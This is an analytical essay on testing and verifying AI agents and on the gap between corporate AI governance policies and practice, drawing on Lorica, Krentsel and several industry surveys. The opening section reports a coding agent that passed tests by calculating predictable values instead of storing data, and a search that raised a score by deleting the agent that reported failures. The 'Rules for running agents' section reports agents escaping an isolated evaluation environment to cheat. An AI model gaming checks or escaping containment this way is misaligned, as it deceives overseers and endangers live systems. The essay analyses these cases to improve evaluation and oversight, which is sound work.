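The choice of tests matters more with agents, because an agent can try many solutions until one passes. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells an example that Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica gave at the AI Conference, which Lorica helps organise. A coding agent had to speed up a *key-value store*, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every test, but it no longer stored data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the new code calculated each one instead of retrieving it.

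Stoica's group explains the failure in Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues' *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026). An evaluator E checks a program P against written requirements R, under a model M of the conditions in which the program will run:

E(P, R, M) = pass

But people care whether P does what they intend (I) in the real world (W). The *requirement gap* is the difference between R and I. Here, nobody had written down that the database must store the values its users supply. The *model gap* is the difference between M and W, since real users save values that no formula can predict. More realistic test data would have narrowed the model gap, but the requirement would still have been unwritten.

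Krentsel and colleagues think writing a better specification is harder than it sounds, because people recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can state the rule against it. They admit that few people would think to state the missing storage requirement: "certainly we didn't!" A company may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has issued one. An agent can also add requirements that nobody wanted, such as deleting entries more than thirty days old.

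One failure doesn't show how often agents do this, but there are other examples. Krentsel and colleagues cite audits of leading coding benchmarks in which graders had accepted solutions because of vague task descriptions or faulty grading software. Lorica's article on agent optimisation describes a starker case, in which an automated search improved a multi-agent system's score by deleting the agent that reported failures.

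A second agent can overlook the same problem if it reviews the work against the same incomplete requirements. Krentsel and colleagues instead propose a second loop around the usual cycle of coding and testing. When people reject what a deployed system does, they work out whether the requirements, the assumed conditions or the evaluator was at fault, correct that, and have the agent try again. Lorica recommends much the same. The bank would then use its incident review to write new evals.

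### What a proof can establish

A test tries only some inputs, and a mathematical proof can cover all of them. A week after the database article, Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, reported a conversation with Leo de Moura, who created Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. Their main example was lean-zip, a data-compression program written in Lean. Its central property is that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back exactly the original:

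decompress(compress(x)) = x, for every file x

De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted an existing compression library into Lean, got it to pass the tests and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Agents then made the program faster, and Lean rejected any change that broke the proof. In one benchmark, the program, lean-zip, compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust version. Other libraries were faster than lean-zip, which also used more memory.

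Lorica argues that proofs can speed up AI-written software because engineers can let agents attempt risky changes without reading every line. The example supports his claim for a program with a short, exact specification. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* calls for coding benchmarks to require proofs as well. It adds that an evaluator can sometimes prove that code lacks the property the programmer wanted, which produces a specific input on which the code fails.

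But a program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy the equation for lean-zip. To describe useful compression software, the specification needs something more, such as a measurement of file size. The same applies to the key-value store. A proof that it returns the last value saved under each name would have exposed the agent's trick if the proof covered arbitrary values. If it had assumed the test's predictable values, the store that kept no data could have passed. Even the stronger proof wouldn't show that data survive a power cut unless someone had asked for that too.

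Translating a claim into formal language can also change it. Lorica describes researchers who compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, with its Lean version. In one place the Lean version used a stronger assumption and so proved a weaker result; in another it reached its result by different reasoning. The researchers did not find the written proof wrong, but Lean had verified only the version in code.

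Proofs are therefore much more useful to the bank for precise rules, such as "No transfer may create or lose money," than for vague ones, such as "The chatbot must not mislead a refused applicant," which still require evals and human readers. Lorica suggests starting smaller, by using these tools to find bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that a few prompts to Claude led to 16 proposed fixes in the company's own agent software.

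### Rules for running agents

If neither tests nor proofs can guarantee what an agent will do, a company also has to limit what the agent can do. Lorica wants software outside the model to set those limits: permissions, isolated environments, approval thresholds and a way to reverse important actions. Withholding the password to the payments system is a stronger safeguard than a prompt telling the agent to stay out. This is probably his best-supported advice on agents, since it doesn't depend on predicting their behaviour. Isolation can still fail. Krentsel and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised live systems while trying to cheat the test.

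Gradient Flow's *Nine Practical Rules for Agents Doing Real Work*, from August 2026, extends the idea to memory. An agent's memory of earlier work and the official documents it may consult can sit on the same infrastructure, but by default they shouldn't share access and retention rules. A bank might let its chatbot read the lending policy indefinitely but delete what a customer said about an illness. Such a rule is directly relevant to the kind of harm alleged in the OpenAI suit.

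Memory also needs its own eval, because an agent can complete 95% of its tasks without learning anything from them. In *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, Lorica (2026) proposes comparing an agent with an identical one whose memory the team wipes between tasks, and tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. In one experiment, the software had stored the right rule for a recurring puzzle but supplied it on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. The team couldn't tell from a pass rate alone whether to improve what the agent stores or how it retrieves it.

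In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (November 2026), Lorica checked his August rules against agents already in use at banks, utilities and other companies. He found that the rules mostly hold, but warned that most of the published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and people remain responsible for the final analysis. An earlier Gradient Flow guide, *Agentic AI Applications*, shows why people should keep that responsibility. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time. By the same reasoning, a chain of 75 agents that are each right 99% of the time would finish without an error about 47% of the time, unless later agents catch earlier mistakes.

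The guide recommends giving an agent more independence as its measured performance improves. At first people supervise everything. Then the agent handles routine, low-risk tasks alone. Later people deal only with exceptions, and finally they just review its work from time to time. The guide also calls for logs that the agent can't alter. Connecting permissions to evals in this way is reasonable, but the measurements have to cover the tasks the agent is about to take on, because a good record on small refunds is weak evidence about large ones.

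After talking to engineers at Lyft, the ride-hailing company, Lorica added the qualification that scripting every step can leave an agent unable to handle situations its developers didn't foresee. Lyft therefore sends sensitive cases about fraud or safety to people but lets the agent decide how to work through the rest. Its teams also share an evaluation service that combines records of what agents did in use with offline tests and automated scoring.

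Lyft divides responsibility among staff who know customer support, who write the prompts for simpler problems, engineers, who review those prompts before deployment, and data scientists, who run the evals. Each group checks something the others might miss. But if a prompt passes all these checks and still treats some customers unfairly, this division of work doesn't establish who accepted that risk. Lorica's 2019 list of records included that person's name, which is at least as important to record for an agent as for a loan model.

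## How far company practice lags behind policy

In 2025 Lorica tried to find out how many companies have the policies, named owners, monitoring and incident plans he had been recommending. Gradient Flow ran its 2025 AI Governance Survey online from 14 February to 29 May. It recruited people through its own newsletter and that of its sponsor, Pacific AI, and through industry partners and online advertising. Of the 351 people who answered, 91% worked for organisations with operations in the US, and 43% were "technical leaders", a group that runs from engineering managers to top executives. For the governance questions, Gradient Flow dropped people whose organisations had no active interest in generative AI, which left 316.

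Pacific AI sells tools and audits that help companies comply with AI rules. Its chief executive, David Talby, co-wrote the 2019 articles on record-keeping with Lorica. Gradient Flow acknowledges Pacific AI's sponsorship at the end of its report, next to a link to its statement of editorial independence. Pacific AI used the results to promote a free set of policy documents in its press release, *2025 AI Governance Survey Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). The release dates the survey to April and May, which doesn't match Gradient Flow's account. That August, Lorica and Talby presented the findings together in *2025 AI Governance Survey* (Lorica, 2025), an episode of The Data Exchange. A wide gap between policy and practice is good for Pacific AI's business, so the survey's measurement of any such gap deserves scrutiny.

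### What people answered

Three quarters of respondents said their organisation had a policy on how staff may use AI. Fewer reported measures that would put a policy into effect. While 59% had a role or office for AI governance, 54% had an incident response playbook, 48% monitored AI systems in production and 45% had a process for evaluating the risks of AI projects. Only 16% had tools for reporting AI incidents.

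| Share answering yes | All | Small (up to 500 staff) | Medium (501 to 5,000) | Large (over 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on AI use | 75% | 55% | 81% | 77% |
| Governance role or office | 59% | 36% | 64% | 62% |
| Incident response playbook | 54% | 36% | 62% | 51% |
| Annual training on safe development and use | 65% | 41% | 79% | 59% |
| Process for following new regulations | 68% | 51% | 70% | 72% |

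Small companies have the lowest figure in every row, and medium-sized companies have the highest in all but the last. Their figure for training is 20 points higher than that of large companies, a difference too big to attribute to chance even in a random sample. One possible reason is that an employee of a very large company may not know what other departments do.

Knowledge of the rules was limited everywhere. Only 30% of respondents said their development teams had been taught about NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, one of the best-known items on the list. At small companies, the figure for most major standards was 14%.

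### How much the percentages can bear

A random sample of 316 would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 316) ≈ 0.055

This sample was not random. People who subscribe to newsletters about AI and its governance and volunteer for a survey on the subject probably work at companies that take it more seriously than most. If so, the true figures are lower. But people frustrated by their employer's neglect may also be more eager to respond, and there is no way to calculate how far these effects cancel out.

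The figures for small companies are even less reliable. People at small companies made up 32% of the full sample. Weighting the three size groups by their shares of that sample gives an average of 54% for governance roles, but Gradient Flow reports 59%. Its figures for playbooks and training are also higher than the weighted averages. Even if all 35 people whom Gradient Flow dropped had worked at small companies, the average for governance roles would still be under 57%. Many people at small companies probably skipped these questions. The published averages fit best if small companies supplied about a sixth of the answers, or roughly 50 people. With that few answers, the 36% reported for playbooks at small companies would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

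Gradient Flow also gives two figures for the share of small companies that monitor live systems, 9% in its key findings and 29% in its closing section, without explaining the difference. Among 50 people, 9% is four or five and 29% is about 15. Neither figure is reliable enough to quote until Gradient Flow corrects one of them.

Gradient Flow acknowledges that yes-or-no questions don't measure how detailed a playbook is or what resources a governance office has. A company with a one-page, out-of-date incident plan could still answer "yes". Gradient Flow adds that, anecdotally, very few organisations have thorough incident plans.

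The training results depend heavily on the question. The figure for annual training on the safe development and use of AI is 65%, but the figure for "regular AI literacy training" is 22%. Among technical leaders, the two figures are 62% and 8%. Some companies may teach safety without teaching AI more generally. The question format may also have contributed to the gap. The lower figure seems to come from a list of practices, and people usually tick fewer items on a list than they affirm when asked about each one separately. The 48% for monitoring comes from the same group of questions, so the format may also explain part of the gap between that figure and the 75% with a policy.

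### Monitoring with nothing to monitor

Only 30% of the full sample, about 105 people, said their organisation had generative AI in production, and 13% had more than one such system. Another 61% were still evaluating or experimenting. Yet 48% of the 316, or about 152 people, said their organisation monitors AI systems in production. So at least 47 of those 152 worked at organisations with no generative AI in production. They may have been thinking of older systems, such as the bank's loan model, or answered imprecisely.

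The survey therefore does not show that half of companies run AI systems without monitoring them. About 164 respondents did not report monitoring, more than the 105 that had generative AI in production. The published totals are consistent with all 105 of those organisations monitoring their systems, or with none doing so. To settle this, Gradient Flow would need to publish the share of organisations with a live system that monitor it. This caution applies most to small companies, only 4% of which had several systems in production, compared with 19% of large ones.

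A company can need both a policy and a playbook before it launches anything. For example, an employee can paste customers' records into a public chatbot even if the company has built no AI of its own. The survey's best evidence of a gap is therefore that 75% of respondents worked somewhere with a policy, but only 54% worked somewhere with a playbook. At least 21% must have worked somewhere with a policy and no playbook.

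### Speed as an obstacle and as a choice

The obstacle respondents cited most often was that their organisations put speed to market ahead of governance (45% overall, and 56% of technical leaders). Lack of budget (34%) and lack of knowledge (33%) came next. Small and medium-sized companies were more likely to lack budget, and large ones were more likely to lack knowledge.

Gradient Flow concludes that "nearly half admit to prioritizing speed over safety", which is more than the respondents said. An engineering manager who names speed as an obstacle may be complaining about a deadline someone else set, and may have resisted it. Governance also includes paperwork with little bearing on safety. Pacific AI goes further, with a headline stating that technical leaders "knowingly" put adoption first, and Talby adds that organisations that ignore the gap are "playing with fire and they know it",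 but the published results don't show what anyone knew.

Later surveys address the gap more directly. In March 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) reported that 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting of AI. Respondents could easily agree with this, since hardly any product gets exhaustive vetting. In September EY published a survey of 202 senior AI executives that covered what their organisations had done. According to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, 47% said their organisation had bypassed its governance process for an urgent deployment. This supports Lorica's reading better than his own data do, although the figure doesn't distinguish companies that did it once from those that do it every month.

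### Why the policy comes first

Many companies write a policy and stop there partly because of pressure for speed, but probably more because of cost. A lawyer and a few managers can draft rules on AI use in a few weeks, whereas monitoring the bank's loan model takes engineers, repayment data and somebody to answer the alerts. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, fits this explanation. The share who thought their organisation highly prepared on risk and governance rose by six percentage points in a year, to 30%, while the shares for infrastructure, data management and staff skills all fell. Deloitte says governance advanced because it depends mainly on executives making decisions and developing policies.

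Companies also organise oversight around the launch. Participants at a roundtable held by the law firm Loeb (2026) said that teams review and approve AI tools beforehand, but that fewer organisations have mature processes for monitoring them afterwards. Some tools went into use without any review. One AI leader whom Deloitte interviewed had discovered that the company had no clear inventory of its active models, so it could not be sure it was monitoring all of them. The head of AI strategy at a large European bank gave Deloitte another reason: many organisations had built their governance for traditional models, and language models then upended that work.

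Staffing may be improving. IAPP's *A view from DC* cites McKinsey data showing that specialised AI governance roles grew by 17% in a year.

### What other surveys found

Gradient Flow does not appear to have published a 2026 edition, so Lorica's data can't show whether the gap has narrowed. Other firms' surveys can't show this either, because their questions and respondents differ.

Deloitte's best-known figure is that 21% of companies have a mature model for governing autonomous agents. That is harder to achieve than a governance role, which 59% of companies had in Lorica's figures, because a company can have an AI governance office without having worked out how to control agents. Only 23% of the companies Deloitte surveyed were using agents even moderately, so many of the rest may have had little to govern. Deloitte also sells governance advice, so it has a commercial reason to stress the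 shortfall.

Survey results depend heavily on who answers. In EY's September survey of executives at US public companies worth over a billion dollars, 98% reported a formal governance policy (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). When the polling firm Ipsos questioned health-care professionals in March 2026, only 27% of the clinicians said their organisation had a published policy on generative AI, as TechTarget's *Survey* reports. Some of their hospitals may have had policies that the doctors had never seen. An executive could report such a policy, but it couldn't guide a doctor who uses a chatbot every day.

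Survey results on confidence vary just as much. The audit and certification firm Schellman (2026) found that 74% of 525 US professionals thought their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today. The accounting firm Grant Thornton found that 78% of nearly 1,000 US business leaders lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent audit within 90 days. Both can be true, since a person can expect to pass without being fully confident. In a 2025 PwC survey of 310 US business leaders, 61% placed their responsible AI programmes in one of the two stages in which such work is part of core operations.

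| What the survey measured | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on AI use | Gradient Flow, 2025 | 75% |
| Formal AI governance policy | Schellman, 2026 | 57% |
| Formal AI governance policy | EY, 2026 | 98% |
| Incident response playbook | Gradient Flow, 2025 | 54% |
| Incident procedures specific to AI | Schellman, 2026 | 44% |
| A *tested* plan for AI failures | Grant Thornton, 2026 | About 20% |
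| Responsible AI part of core operations | PwC, 2025 | 61% |
| Fully mature governance programme | Schellman, 2026 | 27% |
| Mature governance of agents | Deloitte, survey in 2025 | 21% |

Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports the most useful figure in the table, the one for tested plans. A test either took place or didn't, so it is harder to exaggerate than "maturity", and an untested plan may fail when the company needs it. Subtracting this figure from Lorica's 54% would be wrong, however, because the samples differ.

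### Lorica's remedy

The survey report recommends that companies treat governance as part of engineering. Teams should build in observability before they deploy a model, assign clear owners and automate checks, at a scale that suits the company. Gradient Flow's *How to future-proof your AI governance strategy*, published the same year, adds that product teams should own the ethical outcomes of their work and that companies should open their models to meaningful outside audits. It also recommends that governments agree on a small core of shared metrics for bias, transparency and safety, so that conflicting national requirements don't hold back innovation.

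Making product teams the owners would settle who must act when a chatbot misleads customers. It would also give responsibility to the people under the most pressure to ship, if the 56% of technical leaders who complained about speed are typical. The validators Lorica recommended in 2018 were meant to come from outside the project for this reason. The two ideas are compatible if the product team is responsible for the outcome and someone else can stop the release.

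Outside audits could provide a second opinion. Neely reports that, in EY's survey, 92% of organisations that put deployments through formal assurance reviews found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. This is encouraging, but EY sells such reviews, and finding problems doesn't show that the reviews prevented harm.

Shared metrics are the hardest part of the plan. A common metric for bias would have to favour one of the measures that conflicted in the COMPAS dispute, and regulators with different views of fairness would disagree about which to choose. Governments could more easily agree on what companies must measure and disclose, and leave acceptable limits to national law.

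Lorica offers two main examples of good practice. AstraZeneca, the drug company, has a playbook for responsible AI, uses independent audits, and classifies systems by risk, so a chatbot suggesting drug doses would face much tighter scrutiny than an internal search tool. IBM's generative AI products include features that explain model output and check where data came from. Lorica thinks this proves that companies can engineer governance "into the plumbing", but he gives no results for either company. The IBM example shows that a supplier offers these features, but not whether its customers' systems fail less often.

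More is known about AstraZeneca. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022), three of whose five authors worked there, describes the company's approach. After the board published ethical principles in November 2020, AstraZeneca wrote more detailed guidance, set up an internal advisory service and a board to review high-risk uses, and commissioned the audit. Staff spent "countless meetings" on which systems the rules should cover, and eventually gave up on a precise definition of AI and described the kinds of system they meant. Independent business areas could develop their own arrangements, but the basic requirements had to apply everywhere, including to bought systems, because otherwise managers could avoid them by outsourcing a risky project.

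AstraZeneca did not find a good way to tell whether any of this worked. Mökander and colleagues note that fairness and transparency are hard to quantify, and that counting completed procedures tends to turn governance into box-ticking. Mökander and Floridi followed the company for 12 months before and during its audit, and *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022) also lists measuring actual outcomes among the main difficulties. AstraZeneca's experience is good evidence that a large, decentralised company can put a scheme like Lorica's into operation, but it provides no evidence that the scheme reduces harm.

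### Whether governance speeds deployment

Gradient Flow claims that governance can save companies time, because automated checks reduce the risk of failures in production. If so, companies in a hurry would have less reason to skip it. Gradient Flow also says that the most successful organisations, which it defines as those with several systems in production, have built monitoring, risk assessment and incident response into their engineering. About 46 respondents (13%) belonged to such organisations. Gradient Flow doesn't publish a breakdown comparing their practices with everyone else's, so readers can't check that claim against the survey.

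The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on how long the checks take. Suppose a failed release costs the bank 20 weeks of repairs, and checks reduce the chance of failure from 20% to 10%. The checks then save an average of two weeks of repairs per release, so they speed the bank up only if they take less time than that. Slower checks may still be worthwhile for the customers' sake. This is a good argument for automating routine checks, but it doesn't show that governance in general saves time.

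In Schellman's survey, 78% of organisations with mature governance had agents in production, compared with 22% of those whose governance was still developing. State of AI's *Everything You've Been Told About AI Governance Slowing You Down Is Wrong* (2026) concedes that this correlation doesn't show which causes which. Companies may write rules because they already have agents running, and a company with plenty of money and good engineers is likely to have both agents and mature governance. Respondents also rated their own maturity, and Schellman has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells certification.

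State of AI goes too far in claiming that one can no longer argue that governance slows companies down. If rich companies have both more rules and more agents, the same figures could appear even if every review delayed a launch by a month. When Schellman asked what governance had contributed, fewer than half of respondents (43%) mentioned easier scaling and innovation.

Business leaders also report that governance delays AI projects. In a 2026 survey of 1,200 business decision-makers by OneTrust, which sells governance software, and Sapio Research, 96% said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the past year, according to EconoTimes. That figure includes respondents who had only one project complicated, but a third had also seen employees turn to unapproved AI because approved tools or processes weren't available quickly enough. At those companies,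 slow governance weakened oversight as well as delaying it. Mökander and colleagues also warn that red tape could restrict the development of potentially lifesaving procedures.

Grant Thornton's survey let respondents name up to three organisational reasons why AI projects had failed or underperformed. Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues* reports that the most common answer, at 46%, was "governance or compliance barriers". That phrase could describe a project that failed for lack of controls or one that stalled while awaiting approval, so the figure can be cited in support of either more governance or less.

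A company could test this itself by introducing automated checks in some product teams a few months before others and comparing how long each group takes to release a system, how often it has to withdraw one, and how many people use unapproved tools in the meantime.
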